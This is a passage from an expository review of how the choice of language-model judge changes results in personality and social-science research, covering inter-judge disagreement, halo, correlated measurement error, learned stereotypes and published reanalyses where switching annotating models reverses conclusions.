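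Their study also shows that a judge can change a result by failing to rate some of the texts. With a short prompt, Phi-3 gave unusable answers for more than 80% of the essays, and Mistral for none. GPT-4 failed on about 5% of the Reddit posts, apparently because of its safety filters, which are unlikely to block a random selection of posts. Di Cursi and colleagues dropped unusable answers before calculating performance, as most researchers would. Two judges can then produce different correlations partly because they have rated different texts. A more detailed prompt eliminated almost all of Phi-3's unusable answers, but made the models more likely to say that a trait was present.

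### More favourable results

Models may still be able to infer personality from what people write, despite the weak correlations. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (Matšenas, Lello and colleagues, 2026), 33 people chatted with Gemini 2.5 Flash about 20 questions, four for each Big Five trait. A scoring model then rated each person from all 20 conversations. Its ratings correlated with scores on a 50-item questionnaire at .38 for agreeableness, .42 for conscientiousness, .44 for neuroticism, .46 for openness and .58 for extraversion. With so few people, the intervals are wide, roughly .04 to .64 for agreeableness and .30 to .77 for extraversion.

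The questions probably account for much of the improvement. One asks whether, after an exhausting day, the person would rather be alone or call a friend, which is close to an extraversion item. The interviews with 102 and 555 people were about recent events, which someone can describe at length without revealing whether they enjoy company. The longer questionnaire would also help, because two items measure a trait less reliably than ten. Matšenas and colleagues used only one scoring configuration, so their study does not show whether another judge would do as well.

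*Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (2026), by Aidan Wright and colleagues, also reports a favourable result. It used several commercial models, and the models did at least as well as people who knew the participants. According to the University of Michigan's *Say what’s on your mind*, the result covers key behaviours and daily emotions as well as personality.

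The choice of scoring model can affect results even when people write specifically for a personality assessment. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* compares ways of scoring a large sample of written answers. Scores agreed more closely with self-reports when the model was more sophisticated and when the researchers had customised it more for the task. Models given only a prompt, without training examples, agreed least, and most of the other studies used their judges this way.

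### Several judges and an assigned trait

When researchers assign a trait to a chatbot, they can check each judge's rating against the trait they assigned. In *Can LLM Agents Maintain a Persona in Discourse?*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025) had pairs of models debate 100 topics, such as whether the government should pay for public transport. They assigned each speaker a high or low level of every Big Five trait, using 20 random combinations. Five judge models read the debates and labelled each speaker high or low on each trait. One judge, a DeepSeek model, gave invalid answers more than 40% of the time, and the researchers left it out of the accuracy results.

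They report the percentage of high and low speakers that each judge labelled correctly. Assuming half the speakers were assigned each level, these percentages can be used to calculate the correlation between the assigned level and the judge's label. The table shows this correlation for the first speaker in debates between GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. An uneven split would change the values, but the range for extraversion would still be wide.

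| Assigned trait | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | .59 | .54 | .53 | .45 |
| Openness | .40 | .36 | .40 | .38 |
| Conscientiousness | .18 | .22 | .16 | .22 |
| Extraversion | .58 | .50 | .43 | .17 |
| Neuroticism | .37 | .26 | .26 | .24 |

GPT-4o recognised 63% of the speakers assigned high extraversion, but Qwen recognised only 16%. Someone using GPT-4o as judge would conclude that the extraversion instruction strongly affected how the speaker debated, whereas with Qwen it would seem to have had little effect.

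The correlations for openness hardly differ, although the judges used the labels very differently. GPT-4o labelled almost everyone as open, so it was correct for 98% of the high-openness speakers but only 31% of the low-openness ones. Qwen was correct for 77% and 61%. The choice of judge would therefore heavily affect a study of how open the speakers are on average, but not a study of whether the instruction worked.

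The other speaker in the debate mattered too. In debates against DeepSeek, GPT-4o recognised 7% of the first speakers with high extraversion, down from 63%. Bhandari and colleagues also measured agreement among the judges with Fleiss' kappa, which is similar to Cohen's kappa but allows more than two raters. Depending on the debates and the speaker, it ranged from .10 to .29 for extraversion, the lowest of any trait overall, and from .25 to .70 for openness.

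### Second judges in research on emotional conversations

Studies of how chatbots respond to people in distress also rely on judges, and several papers from 2026 add a second judge. These papers mostly compare chatbots or experimental conditions rather than people's traits, but some recalculate the effect with the second judge's ratings, which Nagao and colleagues did not do.

*The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (2026) tests whether six commercial models endorse a premature decision more readily when the user sounds distressed. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 324 generated conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them again because Gemini was also one of the models tested. The two sets of scores correlated at .94. The main finding held with Claude's scores, in which distress raised endorsement from 27.9 to 41.8 points.

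The comparison between models depended more on the judge, even though the two judges' scores correlated at .94 over the whole dataset. By Gemini's scores, distress raised endorsement by 22.6 points in Gemini Pro and 19.8 in Gemini Flash, so the two models looked about equally susceptible. By Claude's scores, the increases were 25.2 and 13.2, so Pro looked almost twice as susceptible as Flash. If the conversations were evenly divided, each effect comes from only 18 conversations per condition, and a few different scores are enough to change it.

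In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), GPT-5.3 wrote emotional-support replies and then scored them, and Qwen3.8-Max scored the same replies independently. Seven of the eight interactions tested (cases where the effect of one experimental factor depends on another) gave the same result with both judges. The eighth, which concerned emotional amplification, or how far a reply intensifies the user's feelings, was significant with Qwen's scores (p = .001) but not with GPT-5.3's (p = .11). The judges also agreed least on amplification, with a coefficient of .52 compared with .62 to .85 for the other individual qualities. A researcher who had used only GPT-5.3 would have reported seven effects instead of eight, although a result that is significant with only one judge does not prove that the judges differ.

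*Lost in Delusion* (2026), which studies conversations with simulated users who express delusions or distress, also reruns its main analysis with Llama 3.3 70B in place of Qwen3-30B. It reports how closely each of three candidate judges agrees with human annotators. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) uses Gemini 2.5 to check GPT-4o's ratings of emotionally and ethically sensitive dialogues, and concludes that the choice of judge does not drive its findings.

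A second judge is a weaker check when both judges differ from people in the same way. In *Who Is Your Ideal Companion?* (2026), two judges ranked companion chatbots almost identically, equivalent to a rank correlation of about .94, but their correlation with the average human ranking was .545. Human and model raters both scored emotionally secure interactions highest and dismissive ones lowest, but the judges ranked one DeepSeek model higher than people did. Some of the gap comes from disagreement among the four human annotators, who agreed only moderately with each other.

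### Which traits look robust?

Correlations involving openness are the most consistent across rating models, though they are modest. Four judges recovered openness about equally well in the debates, both GPT models' ratings had a small positive correlation with self-report in the 102 interviews, and openness was linked to questioningness for all three models in the persona study. The consistency does not extend to average levels, since the judges in the debates disagreed widely about how many speakers were open.

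Ratings of neuroticism seem reliable mainly when a prompt has made the trait extreme. The two judges in the study by Nagao and colleagues rarely disagreed about a chatbot instructed to be anxious and unstable, but in the debates every judge missed most of the speakers assigned high neuroticism. Judges agree weakly on agreeableness when nearly all speakers are polite, but their results are fairly consistent when some speakers are instructed not to be. Extraversion results depend most on the choice of judge. The trait's correlation with emotional style changed more between judges than any other correlation in the persona study's main dataset, and judges in the debates differed more in how well they recovered extraversion than in how well they recovered any other trait. Judges tend to agree better on behaviour that is explicit in the text, such as the refusals and warnings used for Contreras's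 guardedness scores.

Much of this evidence concerns whether judges give similar scores. Only a few studies recalculate a relationship with different ratings, and they relate a model's self-description to its behaviour, an instruction to its effect, or a rating to a questionnaire. Apart from the persona study, none correlates a speaker's judged personality with the same speaker's judged conversational style and then repeats the calculation with another judge.

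## Why can two judges find different correlations in the same text?

A judge's score partly reflects the quality it is meant to measure and partly reflects error. Purely random error pulls a correlation towards zero. Error that is correlated with the other variable can raise or lower the correlation, or even reverse its sign. Two judges rarely make the same errors, so they can find different correlations in the same text.

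### Random error

Suppose the errors in two scores have nothing to do with each other or with either true score. They widen the spread of both scores but leave the covariance (the average product of the two scores' distances from their means) unchanged. Because reliability is a share of variance, a reliability of .64 makes the observed standard deviation 1/√.64, or 1.25, times the true one. Dividing the unchanged covariance by the two larger standard deviations gives

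observed r = true r × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

Charles Spearman showed in 1904 that the expected correlation between two measures equals the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Suppose extraversion and expressiveness truly correlate at .30, and a questionnaire measures extraversion with a reliability of .8. If a judge's expressiveness scores have a reliability of .5, the expected correlation is .30 × √.40, or .19. If another judge's scores have a reliability of .9, it is .25. In a sample of 100 people, a correlation of .25 is statistically significant at the 5% level, but .19 is just below the threshold.

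Changing the judge in this way multiplies the correlation between expressiveness and each questionnaire trait by the same factor, here √(.5/.9), or about .75. The correlations keep their signs and their order, so random error cannot explain a change of sign as large as the one in the correlation between extraversion and emotional style in the persona study.

A judge that uses only a few points of the scale also shrinks correlations. Suppose expressiveness follows a bell curve and correlates with a trait at .30. A judge that gives the less expressive half of the speakers a 3 and the other half a 4 reduces the correlation to .24. If only the top tenth get a 4, it falls to .18, even though the judge never scores a less expressive speaker above a more expressive one. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) reports a related problem. Its judge was usually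 within one point of the average of 16 human experts on a five-point scale, but where both gave scores near the maximum, the scores varied too little to compare their rankings.

### One judge for both scores

When one judge scores both the trait and the behaviour, the two errors may correlate with each other, which adds a second term:

observed r = true r × √(rel X × rel Y) + error r × √((1 − rel X) × (1 − rel Y))

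The table shows the observed correlation when the true correlation is .30 and both scores are equally reliable. Here "rel" is reliability, and "error r" is the correlation between the errors in the two scores.

| Correlation between errors | Both reliabilities .6 | Both reliabilities .9 |
|---|---|---|
| −.5 | −.02 | .22 |
| 0 | .18 | .27 |
| +.3 | .30 | .30 |
| +.5 | .38 | .32 |

When both variables are measured with equal reliability, the observed correlation is a weighted average of the true correlation and the correlation between the errors, with the reliability as the weight on the true correlation. The observed correlation equals the true one only if the errors correlate as strongly as the true scores. Two equally reliable judges can therefore find correlations of .38 and −.02 in the same texts if their errors correlate differently.

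Saccenti, Hendriks and Smilde (2020), in *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error*, derive an equivalent formula for biochemistry. They split each measurement's error into a part unique to that measurement and a part shared by both. If the shared part has the same sign in both measurements, a negative true correlation appears positive once the ratio of shared error variance to true variance exceeds the size of that correlation. Collecting more data doesn't correct this, because shared error does not cancel out.

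Their laboratory examples have close parallels in text. A mistake in preparing a blood sample can affect every substance measured in it in the same way, much as one misread joke can affect every score for a conversation. Software can also make opposite errors when it divides one signal between two substances, giving too much to one and too little to the other. A judge that counts Martin's remark about the idiot as aggressiveness, and not at all as expressiveness, may make that kind of error.

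Each reliability in the shared-error formula has to be the share of variance that comes from the construct. Running the same judge repeatedly can't measure that share.

### Error that depends on the trait

Even when the trait comes from a questionnaire, the judge's error in the behaviour score may depend on it. Nimon, Zientek and Henson (2012), in *The assumption of a reliable instrument and other pitfalls to avoid*, give a fuller formula that includes such errors. If X is the questionnaire trait and Y is the judge's score, the additional term is

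r between true X and the error in Y × √(rel X × (1 − rel Y))

Suppose extraverts are no warmer than introverts but use more greetings and nicknames, which a judge mistakes for warmth. If the judge's error correlates with extraversion at .3, and the reliabilities are .8 for the questionnaire and .6 for the judge, the observed correlation between extraversion and warmth is .3 × √(.8 × (1 − .6)), or .17, although the true one is zero. Another judge might treat the same wording as insincere and produce −.17.

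Such errors can almost cancel out attenuation. Nimon and colleagues used 13 states' average reading and writing scores on the SAT, an American admissions test, and treated long-run averages as the true scores. These correlated at .91. Attenuation alone would have reduced the correlation to .62, but the observed correlation was .90 because the errors correlated positively with each other and with the true scores.

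*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) warns that even a model with 95% accuracy can bias an estimate if its errors depend on the variables under study. For example, a study might have 1,000 conversations, half by extraverts and half by introverts, with 100 hostile conversations in each half, so the true correlation between extraversion and hostility is zero. One judge's only error is labelling 50 calm extraverts as hostile. It is 95% accurate, but it finds a correlation of .12 (p < .001). A second judge makes the same mistake with 50 calm introverts and finds −.12, even though the two judges agree on 90% of the conversations.

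### Halo

Halo, the influence of a general impression on separate scores, is a source of shared error. A judge that forms a bad impression of Martin from the word "idiot" might lower his score for conscientiousness as well as agreeableness, although his messages contain little evidence of how well he plans.

The direction of the distortion depends on which qualities the researcher correlates. A good impression raises the scores for two desirable qualities together, but it raises agreeableness scores while lowering aggressiveness scores. If agreeableness and aggressiveness truly correlate at −.30, both scores have a reliability of .6, and their errors correlate at −.5, the observed correlation is −.38. A study that tests judges by looking for expected trait–style correlations could therefore favour a judge with more halo.

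*When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) had four judges compare chatbot answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. Most pairs of criteria had rank correlations above .93, which Feuer and colleagues interpret as a failure to tell the criteria apart. The judges, which included GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o-mini, are now old. Some of the correlation may be real, because an answer with a serious gap is often incorrect as well. Measuring halo requires removing the part of the correlation that comes from real differences in quality.

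Sunkavalli (2026) attempted this in *LLM Judges as Raters*, an audit of essay scoring, and fixed the hypotheses and decision rules before collecting the data. The audit used 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's school-leaving exam, and 1,400 English essays from ASAP, a 2012 competition in automated scoring. Twelve judges from four developers scored each Portuguese essay three times on five competencies. Eleven also scored the English essays, but the twelfth did not because its provider withdrew access during the study.

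The judges differed most in severity. Their average scores for the Portuguese essays spanned 219 points on a 1,000-point scale, but a uniform difference in severity doesn't change correlations. All 12 judges' scores had correlations between .47 and .56 with the human scores.

Consistent disagreement between judges about particular essays matters more for correlations. It accounted for 14.3% of the total variance, while differences between repeated scorings by the same judge accounted for 7.8%. Averaging a judge's repeated scores reduces only the second, smaller component. Sunkavalli found that most judges needed to score an essay only once for good repeatability, but on three of the four English essay sets even the best judge had larger errors than a second trained person.

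To estimate halo, Sunkavalli used a statistical model to predict each competency score from the essay's overall quality, the judge's severity and the competency's difficulty. The residual is the actual score minus the prediction. If a judge's residuals for different competencies correlate, something other than the essay's overall quality is pushing those scores up or down together.

These residual correlations averaged .26 and ranged from .15 to .49 across judges. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite agreed with the human scores about equally well (.51 and .50), but their residual correlations were .15 and .49. If those were the error correlations in the earlier example, with a true correlation of .30 and reliabilities of .6, the observed correlation would be .24 with Claude and .38 with Nova. A researcher who compared the two judges only on their agreement with human scores would miss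 this difference.

### Do judges show more halo than people?

Sunkavalli first compared the judges' residual correlations on the Portuguese essays with those of trained human raters on two sets of English essays. The human correlations were close to zero on one set and .26 on the other, and their pooled average was about .15. The judges' average was higher by slightly more than the preregistered margin of .10, so the judges seemed to show more halo than the human raters.

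But the comparison also involved different essays, languages and scoring categories. Sunkavalli therefore had the judges score the English essays on the same traits that the human raters had used, and the result reversed when the judges' and human raters' scores were analysed together.

| Same English essays and traits | Judges, range | Judges, median | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| First essay set | .07 to .36 | .19 | .36 and .47 |
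| Second essay set | .27 to .58 | .37 | .53 and .59 |

No judge showed more halo than the higher of the human raters on either set. The human raters' halo values had risen from between .00 and .26 to between .36 and .59 only because the statistical model now included the judges; the human raters' scores had not changed. Halo estimates from separate studies are therefore hard to compare, and a high value for one judge means little without other raters in the same analysis.

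Sunkavalli considers the comparison with people unresolved. The second analysis was not preregistered and followed an outside review of the first result. The audit acknowledges that a clear negative result might never have prompted such a check.

Scoring several competencies in one call can also contribute to halo. In a separate test, six of the cheaper judges scored each competency in its own call instead of all five at once, and the median residual correlation fell from .31 to .16. Five of the six judges improved. Asking for 12 traits and styles in one prompt is therefore likely to produce more shared error than asking for them separately, though separate calls still left about half the residual correlation.

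### Different readings of a construct

Two judges may also score different qualities under the same name, and their correlations would then differ even if neither made an error. Martin's line about the idiot, for instance, could be an insult to the agency or a joke about a vague date. If one judge counts hostile jokes as verbal aggressiveness and another counts only direct insults, the first judge's scores may correlate with extraversion even if the second's don't.

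*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) argues that a judge must choose one interpretation of an ambiguous criterion, and that the resulting score then appears to follow directly from the instructions. A human coder might raise the problem with the researcher, who could rewrite the definition, but a single number from a judge doesn't show that the case was difficult.

When a construct is vaguely defined, a judge may also rely on something easier to detect. Camuffo and colleagues give fluency and promotional language as examples. If a judge relies on fluency, any trait that goes with fluent writing would correlate with its scores, whatever construct it was asked to rate.

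*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) found that 26 judges marking essays from the Thai bar exam differed in how they applied a marking scheme that covered both the final answer and the legal reasoning. One small model, Mini, gave high marks whenever the final answer was correct, regardless of the reasoning. Another, Nano, assigned the same band to any essay without the decisive citation, even if the final answer was correct. More capable judges mostly settled on one of two legitimate readings of the scheme, which had also divided the human examiners. If conscientious candidates cited the law more carefully but were no more likely to reach the right answer, conscientiousness would correlate with Nano's marks but not with Mini's.

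Groups of people can also disagree this way, even when each group is consistent. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge with two groups of people who had rated the same 1,600 summaries. The judge's scores correlated with those of three experts at .43 to .61, but with those of five crowdworkers at only .03 to .07. The crowdworkers' combined ratings were reliable, but the experts' ratings predicted them no better than the judge's scores did. The two groups apparently rated different things, so a correlation with another variable could depend on which group's ratings a researcher used.

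Some qualities seem more open to interpretation than others. In the study of 25 models, Contreras also compared human and panel scores on the 300 replies that both had rated. The average human and panel scores for each reply correlated at .60 for guardedness but only .14 for deference.

### Beliefs about which traits go together

A judge may also fill gaps in the text from what it has learned about people. If a speaker is outgoing but the conversation contains nothing about feelings, one judge may assume that outgoing people talk openly about their feelings. Psychologists call such beliefs about which traits go together implicit personality theory.

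Suppose half of the conversations contain evidence of both a trait and a style, and the other half contain evidence only of the trait. Where there is evidence of both, both judges' scores for the trait and the style correlate at .10. In the other half, the first judge infers the style from the trait, and its scores correlate at .60. If the scores have the same average and spread in both halves, the first judge's overall correlation is .35, most of which comes from conversations with no evidence of the style. The second judge gives the style a neutral 3 when evidence is missing, and its overall correlation is .07.

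*Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026) examined whether a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, associates traits the way people do. The human data came from an online quiz in which about 3.4 million volunteers rated fictional characters on scales such as "cowardly" to "brave". Two traits are close in these data if characters who score high on one tend to score high on the other.

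For each trait, the model's internal activity was recorded on generated responses that expressed each end of the scale, and one average was subtracted from the other. The similarity between these differences was then calculated for every pair of 385 traits. The model's pattern of similarities correlated with the human pattern at .77, and at .71 with near-synonym pairs removed. In both cases, the traits were organised largely by warmth and competence.

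Geng and colleagues point out that the human data measure shared impressions, not anyone's actual personality. A model that has learned these impressions has learned people's mistakes as well as their insights. The study covers only one model and doesn't show that the model uses these associations when it scores a text.

Geng and colleagues also used the model's internal activity to infer the traits of 256 characters from their quoted lines. The median correlation with human ratings was .33, but some profiles were badly wrong. Denny Crane, an absent-minded lawyer in a television series, came out as focused and precise because he speaks confidently. If a judge made this error regularly, confidence and preciseness would correlate in its scores even if confident people were no more precise than others.

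### Error-free relationships or stereotypes?

Models can also make the correlations between psychological scales stronger than they are in people's own answers. In *From Five Dimensions to Many*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) used data from 816 people in China who had completed a 20-item Big Five questionnaire and nine others, on topics such as stress, anxiety and coping. They gave a model each person's Big Five answers and had it predict that person's answers to the other nine. They then compared the correlations between scales in the predicted data with those in the real data.

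The predicted correlations had nearly the same pattern as the real ones. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the real correlations explained 92% of the variation in the predicted ones, but the slope was 1.42, so a correlation of .30 among people became about .43. Every model had a slope above 1. Among five models compared in more detail, slopes ranged from 1.38 for DeepSeek to 1.62 for Claude, so the same human correlation of .30 became about .41 with DeepSeek and .49 with Claude. A researcher's choice of model would therefore change how strong the relationships appeared but have little effect on their pattern.

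Liu and colleagues think the models act as "idealized participants" who answer without the inattention and passing moods that add noise to people's answers. The predicted scales had an average internal consistency of .87, compared with .75 for the real ones. When the researchers corrected the human correlations for unreliability, the slopes were close to 1. Correlations were slightly stronger among 309 people who had not rushed their answers, with a slope of 1.08 relative to the full sample. The models with the steepest slopes also predicted individuals' scores best.

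These results fit the noise explanation, but the correction accounted only for unreliability in people's answers. The models' scores were not perfectly reliable either, so attenuation should have weakened their correlations too. Using the average reliabilities to correct both sides would leave Gemini's slope at about 1.2 (1.42 × .75/.87). The correction also assumes that errors in people's answers are independent, but someone who tends to agree with every statement on one questionnaire will tend to do the same on the next.

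A model can also strengthen correlations by discarding real differences between people, not just by removing noise. Suppose two scales each correlate with neuroticism at .6 and have nothing else in common. People's actual scores on the two scales then correlate at .36. If a formula predicts both scores from neuroticism alone, its predictions correlate perfectly, even if the scales contain no error. The models in this study had only 20 answers per person, so they too had little information about whatever made someone unusual. An ordinary linear regression, which Liu and colleagues used to test the effect of added noise, also had slopes well above 1.

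Stereotypes would have a similar effect. A model that applies the stereotype that anxious people cope badly will produce a strong correlation between anxiety and poor coping. If the stereotype is right on average, it will also improve the model's predictions about individuals, so good predictions don't rule this explanation out. A comparison based only on the similarity of the questions had a slope of 0.99 and fitted the human data much less well. That is evidence against simple word matching, but not against learned stereotypes.

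To test whether the models recover real relationships or reproduce stereotypes, researchers need pairs of traits for which popular belief and careful measurement disagree. They could ask one group of people how strongly they think each pair goes together. In another group, they could measure the traits with long questionnaires on different days and with ratings by acquaintances, then estimate the correlations, corrected for measurement error. The models' correlations should follow these measurements if the models recover real relationships, and the first group's beliefs if they reproduce stereotypes. Most pairs in the existing data are unlikely to settle the question, because belief and measurement agree on pairs such as stress and anxiety.

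For judges that score text, researchers could vary the true correlation directly. They could draw three sets of conversations from a large collection by people with reliable trait scores and human-coded styles, so that a trait and a style correlate at −.40, zero and +.40. If a judge's ratings have reliabilities of .6 and only random error, they should correlate at −.24, zero and .24. If the reliabilities are the same but the judge's beliefs make its errors correlate at +.5, the ratings should correlate at −.04, .20 and .44. These correlations would still rise from one set to the next, but the .20 in the middle set would come from the judge's correlated errors. The conversations should be real, because a model asked to write an extravert's messages may build the same beliefs into the text.

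## How often does changing the annotating model change a study's conclusion?

Psychologists have rarely repeated an analysis with a second annotating model, but researchers who study political and economic texts have done so for thousands of results. They typically use a model to classify whether each text belongs to a category, then use a regression to compare how often the category occurs in two groups of texts. Estimates of how often switching models changes the conclusion vary widely, partly because researchers count different things as a change.

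### Errors in 2,361 comparisons

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of these tests in *Large Language Model Hacking*. They used 18 models to label texts for 37 annotation tasks from 21 published datasets, including tweets, news articles, party manifestos and survey answers. With five to seven prompts per task, this produced 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups, such as that Conservative manifestos in Britain take right-wing economic positions more often than Labour manifestos do. They tested each hypothesis first with human labels and then with the labels from each combination of model and prompt.

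They treat the result from the human labels as correct and distinguish four kinds of error, with "significant" meaning a p-value below .05.

| Error | Result with human labels | Result with the judge's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Type I | no significant difference | significant difference |
| Type II | significant difference | no significant difference |
| Type S (sign) | significant difference | significant difference in the opposite direction |
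| Type M (magnitude) | significant difference | significant difference in the same direction, but of another size |

The overall risk of a wrong conclusion gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a difference in the human labels:

risk = (Type I rate + Type II rate + Type S rate) / 2

The Type I rate is the share of errors among hypotheses with no significant difference in the human labels. The Type II and Type S rates are shares of the remaining hypotheses. The total excludes Type M errors, so the last column below gives their average size relative to the difference in the human labels.

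| Judge | Overall risk | Type I | Type II | Type S | Average error in size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | .312 | .263 | .317 | .043 | .405 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | .316 | .257 | .324 | .050 | .415 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | .366 | .293 | .370 | .069 | .482 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | .503 | .258 | .591 | .157 | .771 |
| Random labels | .526 | .080 | .930 | .043 | – |

The strongest models therefore led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, and the smallest about half the time. By this measure, the smallest models were no more useful than a judge that gave every text the same label. Such a judge would never find a difference, so its Type II rate would be 100% and its overall risk 50%.

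Effect sizes were even less accurate. When GPT-4o's labels gave a significant difference in the right direction, fewer than 3% of the estimated effect sizes were within 10% of the estimate from human labels.

### How serious are the errors?

Some of the wrong conclusions come from very small changes in the labels. Suppose human coders find hostility in 100 of 500 texts from one group and 124 of 500 from another, which gives a p-value of about .07. A model gives the same labels except that it marks four more texts in the second group as hostile. The p-value falls to about .035, and Baumann and colleagues would count a Type I error, although the difference between the groups has grown only from 4.8 to 5.6 percentage points. They acknowledge this limitation. In their data, the Type I rate approached 70% where the p-value from the human labels was close to .05.

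But errors were still common far from the threshold. Type S errors are much harder to dismiss, because both results are significant. The seven strongest models made Type S errors in about 4% to 6% of the cases where the human labels showed a difference.

The human labels were also cleaner than those in most studies, because Baumann and colleagues removed texts the annotators disagreed on. Judges would probably disagree more often if those texts were included, though it would be harder to say which was wrong.

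The 31% figure comes from comparing each judge with people, so it doesn't measure how often switching judges changes a study's conclusion. Two judges that are each wrong on 31% of the hypotheses could agree on all of them if they make the same errors, or disagree on as many as 62% if their errors never overlap.

The seven strongest models have an average Type I error rate of 27%, but for 70% of the hypotheses with no difference in the human labels, at least one combination of these models and the prompts produced a false positive. The two percentages would be equal if every combination made the same errors, so the errors evidently differ a good deal between combinations.

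Across all 18 models, at least one combination gave a false positive for 94% of these hypotheses, and at least one gave the correct answer for 99%. A researcher who tried enough models and prompts could therefore get either answer for almost any of these hypotheses. Baumann and colleagues call this "LLM hacking", after p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one gives a significant result. They also use the term for accidental errors.

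### Which results are most at risk?

The overall risk was as low as 5% for detecting humour, but for some models it exceeded 65% when the task was to identify political ideology, factual accuracy or how a text frames an issue. Baumann and colleagues used a regression to find what predicts an error. The table gives each predictor's share of the explained variance.

| Predictor | Share of explained variance |
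|---|---|
| Whether the original analysis found a significant difference | 56.6% |
| Annotation task | 20.8% |
| Distance from the significance threshold | 10.2% |
| Labelling performance (F1) | 7.7% |
| Which model did the labelling | 2.5% |
| Examples and level of detail in the prompt | about 0.1% |

These are shares of the explained variance. The regression explains only 15% of the variance in errors, so the task accounts for about 3% of the total and labelling performance for about 1%.

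Changing the model or prompt could still change results often, despite the small shares for both. If rewording a prompt corrects one conclusion and spoils another, the average error rate stays the same. McLaren, Cross and colleagues (2026) note in *Magic Words or Methodical Work?* that most evaluations test a single model or configuration, so how these choices interact is largely unexamined.

The risk of a wrong conclusion remained even when accuracy was high. In one essay-labelling task, some configurations had an F1 of .93 but a 50% risk. In a task that involved judging whether tweets were relevant to a topic, the risk was 16% at an F1 of .96.

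A judge that never uses one of the labels can still produce the first pair of figures. The F1 here is an average over the labels, weighted by how common each one is. If 5% of the texts belong under a label and the judge never assigns it, the F1 is still about .93. But the judge cannot find any difference between groups in how common that label is, so its risk is 50%.

Baumann and colleagues used GPT-4o and models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families. All are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so the exact error rates may not apply to current models. Larger models did better, but the gains shrank as size increased. The risk fell by 14 percentage points from the Llama model with 1 billion parameters to the one with 8 billion, and by only 5 more at 70 billion.

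*Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (Timoneda and Vallejo Vera, 2026) shows with three datasets that the choice of measurement can still reverse the sign of a regression coefficient. The paper distinguishes replicability (getting the same result with the same data and model) from robustness (getting a similar result with the same data and another model).

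Annotations can be stable across repeated runs of one model and still change when the model changes. Three runs of Google's Gemma 4 on texts about political advertising gave F1 scores of .5128, .5124 and .5144, so a researcher who only reran that model would see almost no instability. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera add that two models with similar F1 scores can make mistakes on different texts.

### Published studies with new labels

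Yang, Wang, Zhou and Xu (2025) used 15 models to relabel the texts from 14 political science studies published from 2018 onwards. According to a second-hand source, a reader's notes on the paper (*Yang, Wang, Zhou & Xu (2025) — LLM Annotation Evaluation*), the new labels changed the original conclusions 37% of the time. A changed conclusion means a regression coefficient with a different sign or significance, according to another note in the same collection (*LLM Choice Changes Research Conclusions 37% of the Time*). In a thread announcing the paper, Yang (2025) wrote that the coefficients were "highly variable" and often altered the studies' conclusions, but gave no figure.

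The 37% is the share of coefficients, not the share of studies whose main conclusion would have changed. It includes results that moved just across the significance threshold. The original labels came from older, specially trained classifiers in some studies and from people in others, so a difference from the original is not always a mistake by the new model.

The notes also report more extreme cases, in which the estimate ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive depending only on the model. The standard deviation of the estimates was 1.9 times their mean, although such a ratio can be large just because the mean is close to zero.

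Yang and Wang (2026) show in *Benchmark Illusion* that models that do equally well on standard tests can still disagree on many of the questions, so choosing among such models isn't enough to avoid the problem. Two models that each answer 70% of a test's questions correctly can give different answers to as many as 60% of them. On MMLU-Pro, a test of about 12,000 multiple-choice questions, models with similar scores disagreed on 16% to 66% of the questions. Among those that scored above 60%, the range was 16% to 38%.

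Yang and Wang then simulated 10,000 patient records to see how such differences affect a result. The drug's true effect on the chance of a side effect was 1.0 on the logistic scale. Labels from an annotator with 85% accuracy and purely random errors gave an estimate of .62. Labels from an annotator with about 94% accuracy gave .37, because most of the side effects it missed were in treated patients. Another annotator with about the same accuracy missed side effects mostly in untreated patients, and its labels gave 1.43.

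They also reanalysed two published studies with eight models. The first was a trial of reading lessons involving 5,494 American pupils in their first two years of school. Trained people had scored the pupils' argumentative essays, and the lessons raised scores on social studies topics, with an effect size of 0.44. All eight models' scores also showed positive, significant effects, but these ranged from 0.19 with Olmo 3 7B to 0.35 with Gemma 3 27B. On science topics, the effects from the models' scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.22.

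Attenuation probably explains why every model produced a smaller effect than the human scorers, but it does not fully explain the differences between models. Gemma's scores correlated with the human scores at .65. If the human scores were exact and Gemma's errors purely random, its effect would be about .65 × 0.44, or 0.29, but it was 0.35. The model whose scores correlated best with the human scores, at .73, produced a smaller effect than Gemma.

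The second study concerned economic news on Russian state television. Crowdworkers had labelled whether each news item attributed events to Russian officials. In the original analysis, good news was about 24 percentage points more likely than bad news to be attributed to officials, which supported the theory that the channel credits officials with successes and blames failures on others. Labels from some models reproduced this result, but labels from Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 2.5 72B reversed it, linking officials more often to bad news.

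A model that performs well in one study can reverse the result of another. Gemma came closest to the human estimate in the reading trial but reversed the result of the news study. Gemma and gpt-oss-120b, which reproduced the original finding, gave different labels to half of the news items. Deciding who gets credit for an event often requires inferring what the text doesn't state.

### Three frontier models and one rubric

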